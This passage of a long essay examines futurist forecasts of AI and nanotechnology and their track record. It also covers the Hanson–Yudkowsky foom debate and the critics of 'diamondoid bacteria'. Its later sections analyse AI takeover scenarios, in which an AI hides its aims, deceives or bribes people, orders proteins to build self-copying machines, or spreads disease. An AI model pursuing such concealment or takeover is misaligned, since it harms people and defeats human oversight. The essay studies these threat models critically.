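In March 1999 Yudkowsky treated disaster as nearly certain without AI, so *n* was close to 1. The right-hand side is then also close to 1, and almost any AI is worth the risk. He could therefore write that the odds of a hostile AI hardly mattered. His conclusion follows from his premises, but a large change in *n* or *h* overturns it.

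One argument for developing AI first is that nanotechnology could supply enormously fast computers. Somebody could then build a powerful AI by brute force, without understanding it, so the AI risk after nanotechnology might be higher than 30 per cent. Yudkowsky's own fallback shows how this could happen.

### From haste to caution

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), one of several later accounts of how he changed his mind, Yudkowsky says he first began to lose his early faith in technology in 1997 or 1998, when other enthusiasts said that molecular nanotechnology would be easy to manage. They were debating whether attackers would have an advantage over defenders, and he thought the optimists were talking nonsense. Judging by his messages of 1999, this made him more impatient for AI, because he now feared nanotechnology and was counting on AI to save him from it.

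He also had a moral argument for building superintelligence, which he later summarised roughly as follows:

1. If some things truly have moral value, a superintelligence will probably discover what they are.
2. If nothing has moral value, a world in which an AI kills everyone is no worse than this one.
3. Either way, there is no moral reason to hold back from building it.

The first step assumes that a mind will act on what it discovers to be good. But a superintelligence could know exactly what people value without caring about it, much as someone can know the rules of cricket without wanting to play. The second step is also weak, because people can have good reason to want to live even if value is not built into the universe.

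In December 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been mistaken earlier in his life about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He warned that the questions people keep asking can distort one's thinking, even when they are the wrong questions. His quarrel with den Otter may be an example. Den Otter objected to any Power other than himself, so Yudkowsky spent much of his reply arguing that one human's bid for power was hopeless, and very little on what an AI would want.

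By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer took it for granted that AI would be benevolent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features a benevolent AI would need, and argued that its psychology might differ greatly from ours in ways that depended on its designers' decisions. The institute's estimate of 2008 or 2010 dates from about the same time, so he recognised the problem before he stopped hurrying.

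Yudkowsky dates the decisive change to late 2002. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done. He had earlier persuaded another would-be AI builder that friendliness mattered, and the man had lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought this sort of remorse was a trap and tried to avoid it. These accounts date from years after the events, but they are consistent with his messages and papers from the time.

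He now thought that hurried AI would almost certainly be fatal. In the model, this means *h* is close to 1, so hurrying does not help even when nanotechnology is very dangerous. In comments under the 2008 essay, he told Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, that making an AI friendly was part of designing it and could not be left to a separate module. He complained that other AI builders wanted to go ahead without understanding basic problems he saw as "automatic killers", and that they warned him somebody else would take the prize if he delayed. He had made a similar argument for hurrying in 1999, but the threat he cited was nanotechnology rather than rival builders.

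Yudkowsky came to agree with den Otter that a mistake with AI leaves less room for recovery than a mistake with nanotechnology, though his accounts don't credit den Otter with persuading him. The Singularity Institute changed as well, and by 2011 it described itself as a leading organisation for research into the risks of AI. The Plan had called for volunteers all over the world to share their code and improve it as fast as possible. Years later, in a *Scientific American* interview, Yudkowsky told the journalist John Horgan that he wanted AI researchers to be able to work without publishing results that brought the end of the world closer.

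## How accurate were the forecasts?

Yudkowsky's case for hurrying depended on when nanotechnology would arrive, and his date, which the table leaves out, was badly wrong. In 1986 Drexler had warned against predicting when technologies would arrive. Many futurists around him gave dates anyway, and by 1995 Drexler was giving them too.

| Who and when | What they expected | By when | Position in December 2026 |
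|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer with a brain's computing power | 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $1,000 personal computer with the same power | 2030 | Met around 2017 |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the latest | 2023 doubtful, 2030 open |
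| Drexler, 1995 | Assemblers | 2015 | Missed |
| Drexler, 1995 | Revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds | 2026 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1998 | Ten times his 1988 figure, in home computers | 2030 | Roughly met in 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | 2033 | Open |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2005 | Molecular manufacturing | 2015 | Missed |
| Lenat, 2005 | A singularity | 2015 | Missed |
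| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Hall, around 2010 | Working nanomachinery | 2030 or 2040 | Open, but nobody is close |
| Hall, around 2010 | AI that learns new tasks as people do | 2020s | Partly met |

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec's forecast is the easiest to check because he published his arithmetic. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its function better than that of most of the brain.

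1. The retina looks for edges and movement at about a million points in the image, about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to do this once at one point.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina.
5. Matching the brain therefore takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, instructions a second.

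The weak point is the jump from the retina to the whole brain. By the paper's own counts, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would give a trillion instructions a second instead of a hundred trillion. Moravec's figure in *Mind Children* was ten trillion. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Either way, he assumed that the rest of the brain does the same sort of work as the retina, which has little to learn or remember.

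Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions for each, so its speed was equivalent to about three trillion instructions a second, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This hardly tests the estimate, because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply. A three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if the brain estimate had been ten times higher.

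Moravec also admitted that his figure works out to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, probably too few to simulate a real one. The figure applies instead to programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time.

If computers double in power every eighteen months, a hundredfold mistake in the estimate moves the date by only ten years.

### Checking it against real computers

In 1998 the computers available to AI researchers ran at about 500 million instructions a second. A hundred trillion was 200,000 times that speed, or between seventeen and eighteen doublings away. At the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, one doubling a year, computers would reach it in about 2016. At the 1980s pace of one doubling every eighteen months they would reach it in 2024, and at the earlier pace of one every two years, in 2033. He settled on the 2020s, and expected home computers to reach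 that speed before 2030.

Graphics cards, which people buy mainly to play games, come closest to his target:

| Nvidia card | Launched | Price at launch | Trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | $699 | 11 |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | $1,499 | 36 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | $1,599 | 83 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 105 |

This is very good for a forecast made twenty-seven years earlier, even though the 2025 card costs twice the $1,000 he had in mind for a whole machine. The comparison is a little generous because it counts simple arithmetic operations, which a card does thousands at a time. An ordinary processor running ordinary programs is still roughly a hundred times too slow. He also expected memory to keep pace with speed, so that a computer as powerful as the brain would have about 100 terabytes. The 2025 card has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less.

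Progress also did not speed up, though he thought it might. Between 2017 and 2025, the number of operations a dollar could buy doubled about once every five years. Hal Finney warned the Extropians in 1997 that chipmakers would reach a limit within ten years because they could not keep lowering the voltage as the parts shrank. Finney was partly right, since voltages stopped falling in step with size around 2005 and processors stopped getting much faster, but chipmakers kept adding processors side by side.

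Moravec revised his forecast substantially before settling on one. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of Intel's new one-chip computers and match the brain within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he had realised that nobody would pay for this, and guessed that it would take twenty years if AI got the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he stopped assuming special funding and calculated when ordinary buyers could afford the machine. His forecasts changed partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power rose, but mainly because he changed his assumption about who would pay.

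By 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that passed ten trillion operations a second. Human-level AI did not follow, but Moravec had not expected it to, because he doubted that anyone would use a rare supercomputer to imitate one person. Elon University's archive of predictions records him telling *Wired* in 1995 that robots would do every job at least as well as people by 2040, and his *Rise of the Robots* predicts that machines will start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

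Moravec underestimated how much computation companies would eventually use to train AI. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A computer running at Moravec's figure of a hundred trillion operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to do that. But he described the method well. He expected large computers at the factory to work through huge sets of examples, and manufacturers to copy the results into any number of smaller machines. AI companies now train a model once and run many copies.

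### Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil

In 1993 Vinge, relying on Moravec's figures, wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It is hard to say whether he was right about 2023. By then people had the chips and most of the training methods behind today's systems, but no machine surpassed people in all areas. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed earlier attempts to score long-range forecasts and also repeatedly found that forecasts were too imprecise to judge and that forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

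Bostrom's forecasts were more precise. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he made a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the 21st century. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as the least that human-level intelligence would need, and estimated an upper figure of 10¹⁷ from the number of connections in the brain and how often they fire. He expected the fastest computers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, and IBM's Summit passed the upper one in 2018. Both hardware forecasts were correct, but human-level AI did not arrive with either machine. In a later postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

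Kurzweil's 2005 book predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. He assumed that imitating a brain takes about 10¹⁶ operations a second and that $1,000 would buy this by the early 2020s. The best graphics card of 2022 cost more than $1,000 and was more than a hundred times too slow, so this part of his calculation was wrong even if human-level AI does arrive in 2029.

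Assessments of Kurzweil's shorter-range forecasts differ widely. Kurzweil counted 86 per cent of his forecasts for 2009 as correct, while Luu, in *futurist predictions*, rated his forecasts as 7 per cent accurate. They did not score the same list, but differences in how generously they graded must account for much of the gap. One of the graders in *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and had done much better on software. Even in software, speech recognition and translation took years longer than he expected to become as good as he had predicted.

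### Always twenty years away

In October 1997 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the Singularity would most probably come in 2008. He explained that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, a year earlier for each year that passed. If that continued, the expected date would match the current date in the middle of 2007.

Finney answered that the Singularity always seemed to be 20 to 30 years off, as AI had been since the 1950s. He thought people could guess what would happen in the next ten years and tended to place wonders just beyond that period. Yudkowsky had taken the 2035 date from memory and credited it to Moravec. By Moravec's own account, his dates in the 1970s were much earlier and got later as time passed, the opposite of the trend Yudkowsky extended.

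Finney's suspicion holds up fairly well. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another about as much as amateurs did. The most common prediction in both groups was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had a less kind explanation. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the roboticist Rodney Brooks's recollection of a talk she gave in 1993. She had looked up people who had publicly predicted uploading, and found that each expected it around the year they turned seventy. The pattern does not fit everyone in the table. Moravec and Kurzweil both turned seventy in 2018, a decade or more before their predicted dates, though both could still hope to be alive then. Yudkowsky was eighteen when he predicted 2008. Drexler, born in 1955, fits very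 well because he expected uploading by 2026. Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern in their larger collection.

### Drexler and the forecasts of 1995

Drexler's dates for uploading and cryonics come from "Future Forecasts", a feature in the fifteenth issue of *Extropy*. Reboil lists its seven contributors as Drexler, Max More, FM-2030, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonicist Stephen Bridge, and the computer scientists Mark Miller and Nick Szabo. The developments they dated included indefinite lifespans and machines that would consume asteroids and reproduce. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok scored the forecasts and published the results in *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023). Drexler came last. He had expected complete assemblers, the revival of frozen patients and uploaded minds, all by 2026.

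These failures are linked because, in Drexler's scheme, assemblers make both the repair machines that revive the patients and the instruments that read a brain. When the assemblers failed to arrive, the other forecasts had to fail too. Counting each failure separately makes his record look worse than counting them as one mistake, but that mistake was large and in the field he knew best.

Drexler did much better with hypertext, text with links between documents. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on a worldwide network of such documents, which he expected within about a decade. At the time, audiences asked people working on hypertext why anybody would want to put documents online. Tim Berners-Lee released the World Wide Web in 1991, and by 1996 tens of millions of people were using it. The Web lacks one feature Drexler cared about, links that lead readers from a claim to its critics. The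 Web needed no new discoveries, though. Computers and telephone lines already existed, and Drexler knew programmers who were trying to build such a system.

In a 2005 piece carried by IEET, staff of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote that they were not experts on AI but were experts on advanced nanotechnology, and so felt "safe in stating" their optimistic ten-year forecast. They added that the more they refined the theory, the clearer it became that little time remained, but refining the theory of a machine does not bring people closer to having the tools to build it.

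J. Storrs Hall, the founder of sci.nanotech, was more careful in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*. He thought a well-funded effort that tried many routes at once might produce limited laboratory prototypes in ten years, but he did not expect anyone to fund it, so he guessed 2030 or even 2040. He also guessed that someone would find the "secret trick" of AI during the 2010s, and that machines able to learn new tasks as people do would arrive in the 2020s. This was one of the circle's best forecasts. Large neural networks began to succeed in 2012, and in 2017 researchers at Google published the design that modern language models use. Hall pictured much of this in robots, and wrongly expected a robot butler to be a status symbol in the 2020s.

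### Where AI stands in December 2026

Moravec's 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He predicted that the flood would cover the peaks in about fifty years.

AI can now do the kinds of tasks Moravec placed in the foothills of his landscape. AI systems finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. But progress was uneven. AI matched people at conversation, which Moravec put among the highest peaks, well before housework. Machines have only partly matched people at movement. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according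 to *Fortune*, but California had just barred them from its freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

The people building these systems now give dates only a few years away. The *Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. That would be 2028 or 2029, and Kurzweil's date is 2029. In November Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg. Legg's term has a less demanding definition, an AI that can do the mental tasks most people can do.

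Both men work for a company that sells AI, so their forecasts call for some caution. But Legg has held nearly the same view for a long time. On his blog around 2010 he gave 2028 as his average estimate for human-level AI, and in 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had formed this view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil. At least one current forecast therefore comes directly from the earlier ones, and its agreement with Kurzweil's is not independent support. Evidence gathered since then is independent, including METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

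### Why dates for AI did better

Many predicted dates for AI were wrong, including those of Good, Lenat and the young Yudkowsky. The accurate ones came mostly from people who extrapolated the falling price of computing, for which Moravec had almost a century of data. Nanotechnology had no comparable measure of progress, so nobody could say in 2005 how close engineers were to building an assembler, or how fast they were getting closer.

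Older forecasts about computers and communications had the same advantage. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technology forecasts for the year 2000. Richard Albright later had experts rate them, and three of the four best-rated forecasts were about computers or communications, according to Open Philanthropy.

Even a long trend can give a wrong forecast. In the 1997 exchange with Finney, a member of the Extropians list pointed out that someone extrapolating the speed record for human travel in 1970 would have expected people to reach Jupiter by 2000. In 1996, Gregory Sullivan had recommended an old article by the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine to anyone tempted to give dates. In *PREDICTION*, he described the article's drawing of a Moon colony with a swimming pool, zoo and golf area, and noted with approval that Stine had not given a year for it.

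Space travel fell behind its trend when governments stopped paying for it. Computing stayed on trend for longer because customers paid for each improvement. A chip twice as good as last year's is worth buying even if it is far less capable than a brain. The same was later true of AI, where systems that could only transcribe speech or complete a line of code already earned money. A partly finished assembler does nothing that anyone would pay for, so its builders would need funders willing to wait for decades, and the US government declined to fund them.

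Hall thought nanotechnology had one advantage over AI because its engineers knew what they were trying to build, while nobody knew how to get a mind to extend itself. He was right, but this mattered less than he thought. AI researchers could try an idea in an afternoon and keep whatever worked, while chemists may need years to make the molecules for one step of Drexler's route.

The forecasters were also lucky. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil had good reasons to expect enough computing power, but none had a working method for turning it into intelligence. When the growth of ordinary processors slowed, chips designed for video games turned out to suit neural networks, which nobody in the table had predicted. So many people had named years between 2000 and 2050 that somebody was bound to be close whenever capable AI arrived. Kurzweil's 2029 would not look like a good guess now if neural networks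 had stopped improving in 2015.

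## What part does nanotechnology play in arguments about superintelligence today?

Nobody has built an assembler, but molecular nanotechnology still turns up in arguments about superintelligence. Writers use it as a model of how one small group could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else, and to explain how a computer program without a body could gain power over the physical world. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about both ideas in 2008. Drexler later rejected the picture of AI that many of these arguments are based on.

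### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, whether one AI project could improve its own system so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky called this "foom". His institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools and keep the results to itself until it could dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw early that computers could help people build better computers, and his skilled team worked on this for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands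 of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had helped only with the easy part of the work. Suppose an inventor expects a word processor to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but struggling with the typewriter takes only a tenth as much of their effort as the inventor thinks. The gain is then 2 per cent, and the word processor does nothing to help anyone think of the next invention. A team also relies mostly on progress made by others. If it produces only 1 per cent of the progress it relies on, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up overall progress by half a per cent. An AI able to do AI research would be different, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next one.

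Hanson thought futurists in general were too fond of self-sufficiency, as he had argued in *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay that he quoted at length in the debate. Futurists imagined space colonies that needed nothing from Earth, factories that made everything on the spot, and small groups that took over the world by their own efforts. He suspected that this fondness came from our evolution in small tribes. Modern people are rich because they depend on many strangers. He pointed out that a self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anybody wants one there.

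### Swallowing the supply chain

Yudkowsky used nanotechnology as the simpler test of his argument. Engelbart had to buy his chips and electricity and could not improve either. A molecular factory that can build solar cells and use the atoms around it needs no suppliers, so its owner could use every gain to make the next one. At present, a laboratory report of a 50 per cent better battery usually has no practical effect, because somebody has to build a new plant to make it. If factories could rebuild everything at once, the same report might set off a military crisis.

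Yudkowsky did not conclude that the first country with replicators would rule the world. Replicators might cover the Earth in two days, by Robert Freitas's estimate, but their owner would still have to design weapons or some other means of control. Self-copying would also arrive gradually. A machine might make 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need an expensive chip, so rivals could keep pace at every stage. He also criticized Drexler's *Nanosystems*, whose assumptions he found cautious everywhere except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Even programmers, who control every bit in a computer, spend enormous effort getting it to do what they want.

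He described three kinds of technology:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can take everything, even if the competitors keep their discoveries secret.
- A competitor who keeps its discoveries secret can pull ahead, but nobody can dominate if they share.
- Progress has cliffs, so one competitor may make a discovery that lets it take over even after everyone has been sharing.

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably of the middle kind and AI of the last kind. This was a large change from 1999, when he expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that hardly anyone would survive.

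Hanson replied that people can treat any big new technology as a fight to the finish, and that if enough of them do, it becomes one. He thought that anyone who claims AI is more dangerous in this way than farming or industry needs a further argument, and he did not think Yudkowsky had given one.

### "Whither Manufacturing?"

In a post called "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson wrote that he thought futurists who pictured a nanofactory in every kitchen had drawn too broad a lesson from the success of personal computers. In the 1970s, he wrote, many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because big machines computed more cheaply. They overlooked the trouble of sharing, and customers bought personal computers instead.

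Making things locally has no general advantage. In plants that process bulk materials, machinery costs rise roughly as the two-thirds power of output, so a plant with 1,000 times the output costs about 100 times as much and its equipment cost per unit is a tenth of the small plant's. Small plants save on transport and can offer more variety, so the best size depends on many details. Hanson also doubted that manufacturing could be fully automated without full AI, since manufacturers rely on skilled workers and often do not know how they achieve their quality.

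Yudkowsky accepted most of this, but he and Hanson disagreed in the comments. Hanson argued that an AI would find it harder to build its equipment in secret if manufacturing was spread around the world. Yudkowsky answered that a clever AI could invent cover stories or pay bribes, and that laboratories already ordered proteins from outside suppliers. Hanson said it might take "more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world". Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, the cell's protein builders, are fairly general factories and can copy themselves. Hanson said this only showed how much intelligence Yudkowsky was assuming, since a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry stronger than everyone else's combined.

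They disagreed about speed for much the same reason. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI's power would grow by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which is one doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong, except for the period after the AI had nanotechnology. He guessed that the AI would take some years to reach a critical point, and would then need to grow by two to six orders of magnitude to get nanotechnology, which is 7 to 20 doublings instead of 66. Most of the growth that Hanson found incredible therefore depended on molecular machines. Yudkowsky added that a two-year takeoff would support his argument just as well. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it.

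Neither man has been right about everything. Yudkowsky expected skill in something like biology research to come from a general mind rather than many specialized systems, and the language models of the 2020s support his view. Hanson expected uploads to come first, and he admired Cyc, Lenat's hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was harmless with any amount of computing power.

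But Yudkowsky also thought that improvements would stay inside the project that made them, because AI programs were too different from one another to share what they had learned. Developers now use closely related designs, copy one another's methods and sometimes train one model on another's answers, and several companies have stayed close in capability. They also depend on a worldwide supply chain for chips. So far, progress has spread much as Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once AI can do AI research without people, which it cannot yet do.

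### A body for a program

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of an AI gaining physical power is in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). He imagined an AI that had worked out how proteins fold. It would order molecules of its own design from ordinary laboratories and persuade someone to combine them. The molecules would form a crude molecular machine that could take instructions, and the AI would use it to build better ones. He thought this might take a week, mostly spent waiting for deliveries. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience that week as about 19,000 years, and he supposed that the AI would use the time to think of a better plan than his.

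Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a version of the story as part of a longer scenario, in which an AI improves itself, hides its aims while it gathers resources, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky described "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines of diamond-like material that would copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. He called this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because an AI much smarter than he was would find something worse.

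But a lower bound has to be something people know to be possible. Living bacteria exist, but nobody has built any part of a diamond one, so diamond bacteria don't meet that standard.

AlphaFold has since done much of what the first step of the 2008 story required, but the later steps have not happened. A designer who knows a protein's shape still does not know everything about how it moves, what reactions it will drive, or how a machine made of many such parts will fail.

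Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, gave nanotechnology a smaller part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The AI in the book's story makes much of its progress with stolen computing power, money, human helpers and an engineered disease, and molecular machines appear near the end. In the book's online notes, under *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the technologies in that chapter speculative. They say it is hard to predict exactly what a superintelligence would invent, but easier to predict that its inventions would come close to physical limits.

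They cite living cells as evidence that tiny factories can exist. Another of the book's online notes, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, points out that algae are solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes build proteins, and those proteins can make other materials, such as bone.

Yudkowsky and Soares then explain why engineers might do better than evolution. A useful mutation takes a long time to spread. In a population of *N*, one that improves reproduction by a fraction *s* needs about

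2 ln(*N*) / *s*

generations. For a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 100,000, this comes to 768. (They give 2,763 for a population of a million, but the formula gives 921. The larger figure belongs to an advantage of 1 per cent.) Evolution also struggles with any change that needs several mutations at once. If five genes are each present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five. And weak forces hold proteins in their folded shapes, at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. This weakness helps evolution, because a small change to a protein often gives another working protein.

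This is a fuller version of Drexler's 1981 argument about the limits of evolution. It shows that better machines than cells may exist, but not how quickly anyone could build them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Feynman as a forecaster who reasoned well from physics, but their example also shows how hard it is to predict the pace of progress that way. In 1959 Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit into a speck an eighth of a millimetre wide. By their figures, a modern memory chip holds a fifty-seventh as much in a larger volume, making it roughly 6,000 times less dense. After more than sixty years and enormous spending on miniaturisation, the computer industry is still that far from a limit Feynman thought cautious.

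### The critics of diamondoid bacteria

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023, a physicist who writes as titotal looked for evidence that anybody could build diamond by moving molecules into place with a machine. titotal had help from Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had tried to do such chemistry in the laboratory. The post describes detailed computer simulations, many by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, but no experiment that had built a diamond structure this way. titotal judged the field close to dead and thought a hostile AI would probably choose another weapon.

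When *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* also appeared on the website LessWrong, one reader answered that two or three private companies were pursuing the chemistry. Another noted that people had been discussing self-copying machines of this kind since 1986, so Yudkowsky had not made up the idea. Both points are fair, but neither changes the lack of experiments.

Other critics asked whether such machines would outdo living cells. *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a microscopic machine could not melt its materials as a 3D printer does, because heat spreads too fast over such short distances. Lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a replicator that used scarce elements would face the same limit. Yudkowsky's version avoids this for most of its bulk because it takes its materials from the air. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the same writer adds that "strength"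 covers several properties. A large diamond resists impact less well than some protein materials, and badly joined diamond grains can crumble like sand.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* raises an objection that applies to almost any route to nanobots. It argues that even a superintelligence would need good laboratories, precise experiments and a series of prototypes with detailed reports of how each one failed, because existing knowledge does not settle how new molecular machines would behave. When several possible worlds fit the limited data, more reasoning cannot determine which one is real.

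Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to spend some time on experiments but do not expect this to hinder it much. Experiments would limit it in the same way as they limit Drexler's fast engineer. If a tenth of a ten-year project is spent waiting for experiments, even a very fast AI needs a year. An AI might shorten the wait by planning its experiments better or running many at once, but more experiments would require more laboratories, which somebody is more likely to notice.

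### Does the argument need nanotechnology?

An AI hostile to people would need some way to gain physical power, but not necessarily nanotechnology. It might hire or deceive people, take control of robots and weapons, break into computer networks or spread disease. Yudkowsky often compares the situation to playing a much stronger chess program, where anyone can predict that they will lose without predicting the program's moves. In chess, though, both sides start with the same pieces, while an AI running in somebody else's data centre has to acquire resources first.

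How much a refutation of one route matters depends on whether the routes share a weakness. Suppose there are five, each with a 30 per cent chance of working, and each independent of the others. (The numbers are only illustrative.) The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Removing diamondoid bacteria leaves four routes and lowers the chance that at least one works only to 0.76. But if every route also requires the AI to succeed without long experiments, and there is an even chance that it can, the chance that at least one of the five works falls to about 0.42. titotal's criticism removes only one route, so it has a limited effect. The objection about experiments matters more because it applies to every route, though it affects some, such as persuading people, much less than others.

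Nanotechnology would also make an AI independent quickly. An AI that killed the people who run its power stations and chip factories would soon stop working, unless it had something to replace them. Suppose it secretly controls an industry one millionth the size of the world's. It needs about twenty doublings to catch up:

| Time to double | Time to match the world's industry |
|---|---|
| One day, about as fast as algae | 20 days |
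| One month | 20 months |
| One year | 20 years |

A machine economy that doubled every year would be growing extremely fast by historical standards, but people would still have years to notice it. They might not use those years well, because by then they might depend on the AI for their living. The argument that AI could take over therefore doesn't depend on molecular machines, but the argument that it could do so in a few weeks, with no warning, requires them or something equally fast and self-sufficient, possibly built from living cells.

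The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the focus on rogue AI has misled people, because many find a rogue AI implausible and so wrongly dismiss the whole risk. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is that superintelligence would give great power and make dangerous technologies much easier to develop. On this view, it matters less whether an AI or a human decides to use a molecular weapon, which returns the argument to Mark Gubrud's position in 1997.

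### Drexler's dissent

Drexler had his own ideas about AI for decades before he wrote them up, and he attributed the delay to procrastination. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he remarked that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that it was now the other way around. He had already given versions of the talk at OpenAI and DeepMind.

The full argument came out in 2019 as *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report of about 200 pages for the Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thought that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had begun in the wrong place, by imagining a single mind with goals and asking how to control it. He began with how engineers develop AI:

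1. Developers build systems that do particular tasks, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Drexler called these services.
2. Developing a new AI system also consists of tasks, such as proposing designs, preparing data and running tests. Services can take these over one at a time.
3. AI research then speeds up, until people have a service that develops other services on request.
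4. Together the services can do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, although none of them needs a lasting goal of its own.

Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model keeps the feedback in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion but places it in a whole industry instead of one mind. Drexler argued that people tend to treat learning and doing as a single process because a human does both with the same brain. Developers can train an AI system in one place, copy it, and use the copies elsewhere for tasks with a definite end. A system could be superhuman at designing molecular machines without having any plans to use them.

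In Drexler's account, an AI designs nanotechnology because somebody asks it to, whereas in the usual story it does so because it wants power. What matters for Drexler is therefore who asks and what other people can do about it. He did not think this made the world safe, since people could use AI services for weapons or oppression, and somebody might still build a powerful agent. But other people would already have superhuman services to help them resist that agent.

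Drexler had changed his mind about nanotechnology in a similar way by 2004, when he turned from self-replicating machines to factories. In both nanotechnology and AI, he came to think that people could have the productive power without free-roaming replicators or autonomous agents.

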